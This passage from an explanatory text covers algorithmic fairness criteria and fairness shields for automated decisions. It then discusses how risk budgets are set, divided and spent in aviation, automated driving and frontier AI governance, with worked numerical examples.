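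In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people instead of groups. Their requirement is that similar people get similar treatment, or formally

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is the distance between persons x and y for the task at hand, and D is the distance between the distributions of decisions they face. For loans, D can be the difference in approval probability. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points.

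A requirement to treat similar people similarly lies between a per-action rule and a group constraint. An examiner must compare two people to find a breach, but doesn't need to measure a rate across a population. If the decisions are random, the examiner also needs to know their probabilities. For example, if a bank independently approves two similar applicants with probabilities of 60% and 58%, they will get different answers about 48% of the time, even though the bank treats them almost identically.

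The requirement rules out sharp cut-offs. If a bank approves everyone with a credit score of at least 650, applicants who score 649 and 650 are nearly the same but have approval chances of 0% and 100%. To comply, the bank has to let the probability of approval rise gradually with the score, which means deciding borderline cases partly by chance.

Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. A bank could reach demographic parity by approving the 50 safest applicants in group A and 50 people picked at random from group B. Equal rates for two large groups can also hide unequal treatment of a smaller subgroup. Conversely, a bank that treats similar people similarly may still approve fewer people from group B if more of them are far from the applicants it approves. The main practical difficulty is choosing the distance d, since anyone who disputes a decision can also dispute who counts as similar.

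### Why the group measures conflict

The bank in the table has equal precision and equal miss rates across groups, but its false positive rates differ. Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) shows that when precision and miss rates are equal, this difference is unavoidable if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would repay.

Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate (the share of would-be repayers whom the bank refuses) and v the precision. Out of N applicants, the bank correctly approves (1 − m)bN. These make up a share v of all approvals, so the number of wrong approvals is (1 − m)bN × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − b)N people who would default gives

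false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

With a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. A base rate of 50% then gives a false positive rate of 20%, and a base rate of 25% gives about 6.7%. The false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the bank makes no wrong approvals.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the base rate. Let x be the average score of the people who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. Then bx + (1 − b)y = b, which rearranges to

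y = (1 − x) × b/(1 − b).

For group A this means y = 1 − x, and for group B it means y = (1 − x)/3. Both x and y can be the same in the two groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

### Which measure should yield?

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

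Corbett-Davies and Goel, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), favor applying the same risk threshold to everyone and accepting the error rates that result. They argue that even under the same standard, error rates differ between groups, partly because the groups' risks are distributed differently. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who introduced equalized odds in 2016, argue that requiring equal error rates moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can improve the predictions.

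The answer depends partly on who suffers from an error. To equalize the false positive rates in the loan table at 20%, the bank would have to approve ten more people in group B who would default. Precision in that group would fall from 80% to 57%, and those ten people would have debts they couldn't pay. In a criminal court, a false positive can mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended, so the case for equalizing that rate is much stronger.

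The choice of fairness requirement also depends on whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate that group's risk. Equalizing error rates computed from the same records doesn't fix this. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it doesn't use recorded outcomes.

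The conflict is less severe if small gaps are acceptable. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the same precision and miss rate give false positive rates of 20% and 18.5%. Better prediction also helps. If precision rises to 95% and the miss rate falls to 5%, the original two groups have false positive rates of 5% and 1.7%.

### The four-fifths guideline

US agencies that enforce employment law have long used a ratio instead of a difference. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. If the table showed hiring decisions, the ratio would be 25% to 50%, or one half, well below that threshold.

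Comparing selection rates by ratio can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them by difference. Rates of 5% and 3% are only two percentage points apart, but their ratio is 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 90% and 75% are 15 points apart, but their ratio is 0.83, which passes.

The guideline's legal standing is now weak. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that their approach to disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations as of July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised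 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but that the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule. It also says the EEOC's action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

The law firm Ogletree stresses that the EEOC's agenda states an intention and does not change existing law, and DLA Piper's *US federal* advises employers to keep monitoring adverse impact. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rescinding the guidelines would not remove it from the statute.

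Even when the guideline applies fully, it proves little about any one decision. A ratio below four fifths is a reason to examine the selection procedure, which the employer can defend by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A low ratio doesn't show that the employer rejected a particular applicant because of race or sex, or would otherwise have hired that person. A ratio above four fifths doesn't rule out a discriminatory rejection. Deliberately rejecting someone because of race breaks a per-action rule, whatever the overall rates are.

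Small samples make the ratio unreliable. If an employer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hire each of 20 men and 20 women, the ratio falls below four fifths about 46% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this almost never happens.

### How a fairness shield works

Instead of measuring the gap afterwards, an operator can control it while the system is making decisions. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, do this with a separate program that can overrule the model. Here is how it enforces demographic parity over a fixed number of applicants, T:

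1. For each applicant, the shield reads the person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation. It doesn't see income, experience or anything else about the person.
2. It keeps four counts, which are the numbers of applicants seen and approved in each group.
3. Before deployment, a program works backward from the last decision. Any final set of counts within the allowed gap gets a future cost of zero, and any other gets an infinite cost.
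4. For every earlier set of counts, the program considers each possible next applicant and compares following the model with flipping its recommendation. It takes the cheaper option and averages over the applicants, weighted by how likely each is.
5. During deployment, the shield looks up the two options for the current applicant and takes the cheaper one.

Writing V for the expected future cost and θ(x) for the probability of applicant x, step 4 computes

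V(counts) = Σ θ(x) × min{V(counts after following), c(x) + V(counts after flipping)},

where c(x) is the cost of the flip. The calculation is manageable because sequences with the same counts are interchangeable. For 100 applicants it took about a second.

Suppose the approval rates for two groups may differ by at most 20 percentage points after ten applicants. After eight, the bank has approved three of four people from group A and two of four from group B. The ninth applicant is from group A, and the model recommends approval.

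- If the shield follows the model, the approval rates become 80% and 50%. The bank must then refuse the tenth applicant if that person is from group A, and approve them if they are from group B. If the model is equally likely to recommend either decision, the shield will have to flip it half the time. At a cost of 1 per flip, the expected future cost is 0.5.
- If the shield refuses the ninth applicant, the rates become 60% and 50%. Any tenth decision then keeps the gap within 20 points, so the future cost is zero.

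The shield therefore rejects the ninth applicant if the cost of flipping the decision is below 0.5. If the cost reflects the model's confidence, an applicant rejected this way will tend to be a borderline case.

The guarantee covers every run because of the infinite cost in step 3. An option that could lead to a position where the limit can't be met has an infinite expected cost, however unlikely that position is, so the shield never chooses that option. A safe option always exists at the start because approving everyone or refusing everyone leaves no gap. Limiting only the average difference over runs is a much weaker guarantee. A model that favors group A by 30 points in half its runs and group B by 30 points in the other half has an average difference of zero, even though every run is unfair. If the estimate of who will apply is inaccurate, the shield still meets the limit, but its flips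 may have a higher cost than necessary.

A guarantee that covers every run can force strange decisions. Suppose the limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates is below one percentage point, and the first 99 of 100 applicants are from group A. The shield must approve all 99 or refuse all 99, because a single applicant from group B would give that group an approval rate of 0% or 100%.

### What the shields achieved

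Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. They used five training methods, four of them designed to make models fairer, and set limits of 5 to 20 points on the gap. Without a shield, the models broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but they never broke it with a shield. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which includes this work, gives the first figure as 42%.

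Not all of those violations show that a model was biased. If a model approves each person with 50% probability, and each batch has 50 people from each group, the gap will exceed ten points in about 27% of batches and five points in about 62%. The shield removes this chance variation along with any bias. Removing the chance variation is useful only if the requirement applies to each batch rather than to the model's underlying probabilities.

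With a limit of ten points, the shields reduced accuracy by about zero to 9% for demographic parity and by 2% to 60% for equal opportunity, depending on the setting. Cano Córdoba puts "correct" and "incorrect" in quotation marks when discussing this loss, because accuracy is measured against labels from data that may be biased.

### Offsetting one period against another

If a regulator checks a bank every quarter and the shield restarts each time, the bank's decisions can be fair in each period but unfair over several periods combined. In Cano Córdoba's example, each period has 100 applicants. The first period has one applicant from group A and 99 from group B, and the bank refuses them all. The second has 99 from group A and one from group B, and the bank approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero in each period, but over both periods the bank has approved 99% of group A and 1%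 of group B.

Dynamic shields prevent this by applying the limit to the running total. At the start of each period, they recalculate their decisions to account for all earlier ones. In tests with ten periods of 50 applicants, they met the limit in every run, although the formal guarantee excludes some very unbalanced sequences of applicants. Shields that simply restarted each period met it in 96% of runs for demographic parity and all runs for equal opportunity.

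A limit on the running total lets one period's imbalance offset another's. Suppose the bank receives 50 applicants from each group in each period, and the groups' cumulative approval rates may differ by at most ten percentage points. If the bank approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B in the first period, it could approve 30% of group A and 60% of group B in the second. The second period's gap is three times the limit, but the bank complies because the cumulative rates are 45% and 55%.

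The allowance grows with time. After nine periods with equal approval rates, the bank could approve everyone from group A and no one from group B in the tenth, and the total gap would be exactly ten percentage points. A dynamic shield wouldn't prevent this, though it wouldn't be the cause.

The US Supreme Court rejected a related kind of offsetting in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). On a written test for promotion, 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates. The Court held that the state could not use this final result as a defense against a claim by people who had failed the test, because Title VII protects individuals. By the same reasoning, approving more people from group A in the spring does not make up for wrongly refusing others in the winter.

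One way to prevent offsetting is to keep each group's approval rate within a fixed range in every period, such as 40% to 50%. Each group's overall rate must then lie in that range too, so the total gap is at most ten points. Cano and colleagues built shields that do this, but a ten-point range requires at least ten applicants from each group per period. If a group has fewer, the shield stops intervening until the next period. In tests, these shields met the overall limit in only 83% of runs for demographic parity and 56% for equal opportunity. A regulator could also keep the limit on the total and add a looser limit for each period.

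### Energy shields

The shields described so far choose deterministically whether to flip a decision. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes shields that flip decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the running average moves away from a chosen point. Suppose two companies pay an advertising platform equally, so each should get half the views. When a decision would widen the imbalance, one of these shields flips it with probability 4(μ − 0.5)², where μ is the first company's share so far. That probability is 4% when the share is 60% and 36% when it is 80%.

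Over time, the share settles between the platform's own rate and the chosen point. If the platform picks the first company 65% of the time, this shield lowers that company's share to only about 61.5%. To reach 50%, the probability of a flip must be 23% when the share is 50%, so the designer must place the curve's lowest point below the target. The shield then flips 15% of all decisions in the long run, the difference between 65% and 50%.

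An energy shield keeps the average within a wide range with high probability in the short term, and brings it into a narrower range in the long term. The long-term result assumes that the platform's own rate stays fixed. If the rate changes, the guarantee is weaker.

The experiments on group fairness used three of the same datasets, with 500 people in each run. These are the average results for demographic parity:

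| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Final gap | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Restarted each period | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The energy shields achieved the smallest final gap but flipped about four times as many decisions as the dynamic shields, which still met their own limit. Comparing the final gaps favors the energy shields because they had a long-term target of 7.5 points, while the older shields only had to stay within 15.

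### What is owed to the person whose decision was flipped?

In the ten-applicant example, the shield can refuse the ninth applicant even though the model recommended approval and the decisions so far were within the limit. As with any counter, identical applicants can get different answers depending on who came before them, so the shield meets a group constraint by violating individual fairness. Energy shields have the same problem. They correct the running average more gently, but a random refusal harms the applicant as much as any other refusal.

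The best argument for flipping a decision is that the applicant was never entitled to the model's recommendation. If the model favors group A, it approves some applicants only because of that bias, and leaving those approvals in place keeps people in group B at a disadvantage. This argument is strong for a borderline applicant but weak for a clearly qualified one, so the penalty for a flip should reflect how strong the applicant's case is. The model's confidence is a convenient measure of this, but a biased model can be confidently wrong about the group it disfavors.

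An operator could let the shield change only refusals to approvals, so that nobody loses a loan the model recommended. The shield would then have to act earlier. In the example, once the ninth applicant has a loan, approving a tenth applicant from group A on the model's recommendation would break the limit, and the shield could not prevent this. Approving more people also means more bad loans, and where places are limited, as in hiring, every extra approval takes a place from someone else.

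A hiring shield that rejects people partly because of their race would probably be illegal, even if it prevents a disparity that would itself raise legal questions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars US employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern.

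Where such a shield is lawful, the operator should at least record the original recommendation and the shield's change to it, tell the applicant the real reason for the decision, and offer a review by someone who can reverse it. Cano and colleagues suggest that fairness shields adjust recommendations before a human expert sees them. This arrangement gives the applicant little protection if the expert sees only the adjusted recommendation and assumes it reflects the applicant's merits.

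*Algorithmic Fairness* mentions another option, which is to set a different approval threshold for each group. This still treats people differently by group, so it raises the same legal problem. But applicants can know the threshold in advance and check whether they met it, and the decision doesn't depend on who applied before them.

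## How is a risk budget set, divided and spent?

A fairness shield records earlier decisions and uses that record to restrict later ones. A risk budget works in much the same way, but it adds up expected harm or the probability of failure.

Whoever sets the budget has to specify the harm, the unit of exposure, the limit, and the people who bear the risk. "At most one death per ten million hours of driving" covers the first three but leaves unclear whether a pedestrian's death counts.

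The unit in which a risk limit is stated affects how an operator can meet it. At an average speed of 50 km/h, one death per ten million hours is the same as two deaths per billion kilometers. If the operator halves the speed and the hourly rate stays the same, the vehicles still meet the hourly limit but kill twice as many people per kilometer. Hours spent waiting at the curb with the system switched on also lower the hourly rate without making the driving safer.

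*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk limits across industries. Aviation expresses its limits per flight hour, and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. Many regulators also set one limit on an individual's risk of death and another, societal limit on accidents that kill several people. For US nuclear plants, the individual limit applies to people within one mile and the societal limit to the population within 50 miles.

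A limit on total risk doesn't control how that risk is divided among people. Suppose one delivery robot exposes each of 1,000 people to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, and another exposes a single worker to a one-in-1,000 chance. Expected deaths are 0.001 per year in both cases. But many regulators limit an individual's risk to one in a million per year, and the worker's risk is 1,000 times that limit.

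### Failure targets in aviation

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, sets stricter limits for more severe failures. The limits are orders of magnitude, not exact cut-offs.

| Severity | Effect on the people aboard | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
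| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from dividing a total. In their 1960s safety standard for Concorde, British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of such accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Because adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

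Shares of a risk budget that each look negligible can add up to a large total. Suppose all aircraft of one type fly 60 million hours over their lifetimes. A failure condition at the limit would then occur 0.06 times on average, so it would probably never happen. But 100 such conditions would together cause an average of six catastrophes.

The FAA stresses that these figures are not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Under a separate rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Aviation therefore combines a budget with a design rule that still protects passengers if someone has miscalculated a probability.

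### A target for automated driving

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to define how much remaining risk is acceptable. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation when such vehicles enter the market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

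*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 without changing this criterion. It mainly added requirements for automated valet parking, the first use for which the European Commission is lifting a cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

A cap on fleet size limits total harm, which a rate alone can't do. At the suggested rate, 1,500 vehicles each operating for 3,000 hours a year would cause an average of 0.45 deaths a year. A million vehicles would cause 300. This may be acceptable if they replace human drivers who would have caused at least as many deaths. If they add to the total amount of driving instead, those deaths are additional, and a fixed budget for the whole fleet would require a lower rate as the fleet grew.

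The new global rules for autonomous vehicles do not set a single number for acceptable risk. A UN forum approved the rules, the first worldwide regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to sell (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). According to a record of the forum's March session on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts also put more weight on safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria.

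### Dividing a total among tasks

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 tasks with at most a 1% chance of any failure. The union bound says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀.

This holds because the sum counts a run with two failures twice. Giving each task a limit of 0.01% therefore keeps the chance of any failure within 1%, however the failures are related. At that limit, the chance is exactly 1% if no two failures happen in the same run, 0.995% if failures are independent, and 0.01% if all the tasks fail together.

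The bound is nearly exact when failures are independent, since the exact limit per task would be 0.01005%. If failures coincide, it is much stricter than necessary, because each task could then have a 1% chance of failure. Repeated quantilization uses up a budget in a similar way, since the expected harm from separate choices adds up.

Dividing the budget equally among tasks is simple but can waste some of it. Suppose each of 100 tasks has a slow method that never fails and a fast method that fails 0.1% of the time. The fast method saves 50 hours on ten of the tasks and one hour on each of the other 90.

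| Allocation | Use of the fast method | Average hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Never, because 0.1% exceeds each task's share | 0 |
| Equal shares with a lottery | On each task with probability 10% | 59 |
| By benefit | On the ten tasks where it saves most | 500 |

The last two allocations both use the full 1%. If the risk on each task can vary smoothly, the best allocation makes the last bit of risk equally valuable on every task. Otherwise, the agent could gain by moving some risk from a task where it adds little value to one where it adds more.

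Allocating by benefit also concentrates the risk. If the ten tasks all belong to one customer, that customer bears all the risk, while the time saved may go to others. Adding a limit on each person's risk would prevent this but reduce the number of hours saved.

US regulation of rocket launches moved from separate risk limits to a shared one. As Koessler and colleagues recount, regulators used to set a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴, about the sum of the old ones. A launch with a risk of 60 × 10⁻⁶ from debris and almost none from the other two dangers would have failed the old test but passes the new one.

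### Randomizing between plans

The lottery in the table improves on equal shares because it lets the agent take a risk larger than one share. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) studies the same effect for whole plans. In its example, a driver may have at most a 1% chance of failure. Path A has a cost of 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, while path B has a cost of 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. Only path A is within the limit. But a driver who tosses a fair coin at the start to choose a path, then follows it to the end, has an average cost of 15 and a failure probability of exactly 1%.

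The coin helps because no available path has a cost and risk between those of the two paths. If a third path cost 14 and failed 1% of the time, the driver would do better to take it every time. Ono and colleagues prove that randomizing can lower the cost only if the set of achievable cost-risk combinations is nonconvex, meaning that mixing some of the available plans gives combinations that no single plan achieves. One limit requires mixing at most two plans, and K limits require at most K + 1.

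They also show how large the saving is. Suppose we add a penalty of 10 to each path's cost for every percentage point of risk. The total is then 20 + 5 for path A and 10 + 15 for path B, so both come to 25. Subtracting the penalty of 10 for the permitted 1% leaves 15, which is the cost of the coin toss and five less than the cost of path A alone. The saving always equals this difference, known as the duality gap.

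After the toss, however, a driver who has drawn path B knows the chance of failure is 1.5%. The limit holds only from the viewpoint of someone who hasn't seen how the coin landed.

### A rover that exceeds its limit on purpose

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same problem can arise without a coin. A rover has to pass through tunnel A or tunnel B, and its expected wheel damage must be at most 5 units. Rocky ground does 10 units of damage. Tunnel A is equally likely to be rocky or clear, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

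If the sensor reports rocks, the chance that tunnel A is rocky rises to 80%, and the expected damage there is 8. If it reports clear ground, the expected damage is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that enters tunnel A regardless of the report has an average expected damage of (8 + 2)/2 = 5. This policy is within the limit and earns a reward of 12. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues solve, choosing tunnel B from the start also does 5 units of damage but earns only 10.

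The best policy is therefore to enter tunnel A even after a report of rocks. The rover has done no damage at that point and could still stay within the limit by taking tunnel B. It instead chooses an expected damage of 8, because the limit allows low damage in the lucky half of runs to offset high damage in the rest. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", because chance decides in which runs the rover deliberately exceeds its limit.

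Whether this is a mistake depends on who bears the harm. A company with hundreds of rovers and a shared stock of spare wheels could reasonably care only about the average. For a single rover on a distant planet, low wheel wear in hypothetical runs doesn't offset heavy wear in the actual one. And if each run endangers a different person, a low risk to one doesn't compensate another for a high risk.

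The remedy is to impose the limit again after every observation. Leaving aside the discounting of later costs, the requirement at each point is

expected damage from actions so far + expected damage still to come ≤ 5.

After a report of rocks, entering tunnel A would bring the total to 8, so the rover isn't allowed to enter it. The best policy that satisfies every such limit is to choose tunnel B at the start, which lowers the reward from 12 to 10. Average damage is 5 either way, so the extra limits don't reduce average harm in this example, but they do stop the rover from going ahead after a report shows that the expected harm is too high.

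Planning for these limits in advance matters. Ho and colleagues also tested a rover that planned with only the average limit and replanned after each observation. It switched tunnels after an unfavorable observation and earned an average of just 6.12.

They compared their method with CGCP, an existing planner that limits only the average, on this example and five other problems. A run counts as over the limit if its remaining allowance falls below zero.

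| Problem | Reward, average limit | Runs over the limit | Reward, repeated limits | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 | 0% |
| Choosing a door with a tiger behind one | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 | 0% |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 | 0% |

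The loss of reward ranges from 2% on the medium rock-sampling problem to 39% on the large one, excluding the tiger problem, where both rewards are negative. Some of the loss on large problems may come from a slower search rather than from caution. When Ho and colleagues made the limit so loose that it no longer mattered, their method still reached a reward of only about 15 on the medium rock-sampling problem after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24 for CGCP.

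The formula deducts each action's expected damage from the budget, based on what the rover knew at the time, even if the rover hit no rocks. For example, if an agent has a 1% risk budget for a month and completes a task that had a 0.6% chance of failure, it has 0.4% left. If the designer instead restored the full budget after each success, the agent could take on such a task every day, and its chance of at least one failure in 30 days would be about 17%.

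The same accounting would remove the benefit of the driver's coin toss, because path B uses 1.5% as soon as the driver takes it. Ho and colleagues prove more generally that, under repeated limits, at least one of the best policies never randomizes.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of a system, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The number of failures averages one per day, whether the copies fail independently or all together. The table adds a third case, in which the operator runs 100 copies of each of ten models and all copies of a model fail together.

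| | Independent copies | Ten groups of 100 | One group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average failures in the worst 0.1% of days | 5.7 | 104 | 1,000 |
| Chance that every copy fails | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.1% |

An expectation constraint doesn't distinguish between these cases. A limit on the chance of any failure favors the single group, which is the only arrangement with a realistic chance of losing everything at once. The union bound doesn't help either, because it limits how often failures occur but not how many occur at once. To prevent a total loss, the operator needs a tail constraint or a separate limit on simultaneous failures.

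Correlated failures can also make a backup less effective. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in a flight hour. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰, below the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophe. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, the chance is about 10⁻⁷, or 100 times the limit. The FAA warns that such independence may not exist in practice and calls for specific studies to confirm it. The studies cover shared causes such as a design error, a maintenance mistake, a fire or a bird strike.

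Copies of an AI usually run the same trained model and receive the same updates, so they have more in common than two control channels do. An operator who assumes that the copies fail independently should therefore have evidence for it. Using several different models and updating a few copies at a time can reduce the correlation between failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, which describe statistically how risks vary together, among the methods for estimating this correlation.

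### Proposals for numerical limits on frontier AI

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues asked whether developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, should adopt risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Such a threshold might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. Developers were instead adopting capability thresholds, which require more safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give effective instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

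Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to harm. Risk thresholds can put cyber and biological risks in the same units, so that a company doesn't accidentally tolerate far more of one than of the other. They also commit the company to a level of risk before it has an estimate to defend. Their main drawback is that risk estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and letting risk estimates inform decisions about a model without determining them.

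Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful attack by at most 0.1 percentage points. The model can then at most double each group's chance. With 100 groups, it can raise each group's chance by only a tenth. A capability threshold derived from a risk limit therefore depends on the number of attackers, which the developer probably doesn't know. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors, while companies know what their models can do.

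For risks that already exist, they usually prefer to limit the increase that a model causes. This requires a baseline, and it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, ten companies could each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Each would stay within its limit, but together they would add 1 percentage point, and nobody has divided the total among the companies.

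The time period is also disputed. Twelve months would suit the business cycle, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so much of the harm would fall outside the period.

Other industries offer little guidance on how large the budget should be. Koessler and colleagues report that accepted probabilities for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year. The UK nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. An operator whose risk falls between two such thresholds is commonly required to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

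### What laws and company frameworks require in 2026

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies can define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, so a company can keep its promise without stating a probability.

Legislation is no more specific about method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments call for assessments of large-scale risks but mostly don't define how to carry them out. The code of practice under the EU Act calls for developers who sign it to model and estimate such risks with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

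*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that developers mostly decide what is acceptable based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that puts a model in the critical tier if it "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". Lower tiers depend on how much the model helps an attacker. If an attack is already possible and a model makes it ten times as likely, the model arguably doesn't "uniquely enable" the attack and could fall outside the critical tier. A limit on probability would count the whole increase.

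### Can the estimates bind anyone?

One argument against binding limits is that the risk of rare AI disasters is hard to estimate. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of nuclear accidents by breaking them down into smaller failures, assigning a probability to each and combining them. Jackson and colleagues argue that this method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. But a general-purpose AI system operates in open-ended settings, its errors can be hard to notice, and nobody can fully inspect how it reaches a decision. There are also few past incidents to study, and testing directly for very rare failures takes an impractical number of trials.

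Estimates therefore depend heavily on expert judgment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may overestimate a danger because of a recent, widely reported failure. A company also has an incentive to produce a low figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and asking different assessors about each stage, which makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the result. Unrelated errors in the five estimates would partly cancel out, but a bias that the assessors share would compound. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of three, their product is too low by a factor of 243.

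Supporters of numerical limits can reply that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it states a number. Stating the number at least lets others challenge it. The methods are also improving. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that gives ranges instead of single figures and records the assumptions behind them. They also describe Bayesian networks, which represent how each stage of an attack depends on earlier ones and update the estimate with new evidence.

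When a risk estimate is a range, someone has to decide which part of it to compare with the limit, and this choice can matter more than the limit itself. Suppose experts put the yearly probability of a disaster between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, with a best guess of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the limit is 10⁻⁴. The company may release the model if only the best guess has to be below the limit, but not if the top of the range does. The stricter standard gives the company a reason to reduce the uncertainty, but it could also block a safe model for years.

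In aviation, which supporters often cite as a precedent, the FAA treats a calculated probability as one piece of evidence alongside engineering judgment and the rule against single failures. The EU's figure for automated driving is also only indicative. Estimates for frontier AI are much weaker, so a probability below the limit shouldn't be enough to justify a release.

There is a stronger case for a weaker obligation. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could require a company to notify its regulator or carry out more thorough evaluations. If the risk estimate is too high, the company faces an unnecessary review rather than a ban on a safe model. If it is too low, capability thresholds may still catch the danger. But a company that estimates its own risk could avoid the review by choosing optimistic assumptions, so the obligation would have little effect unless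 outside assessors or the regulator checked the estimate.

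## How much testing shows that a rate is low enough?

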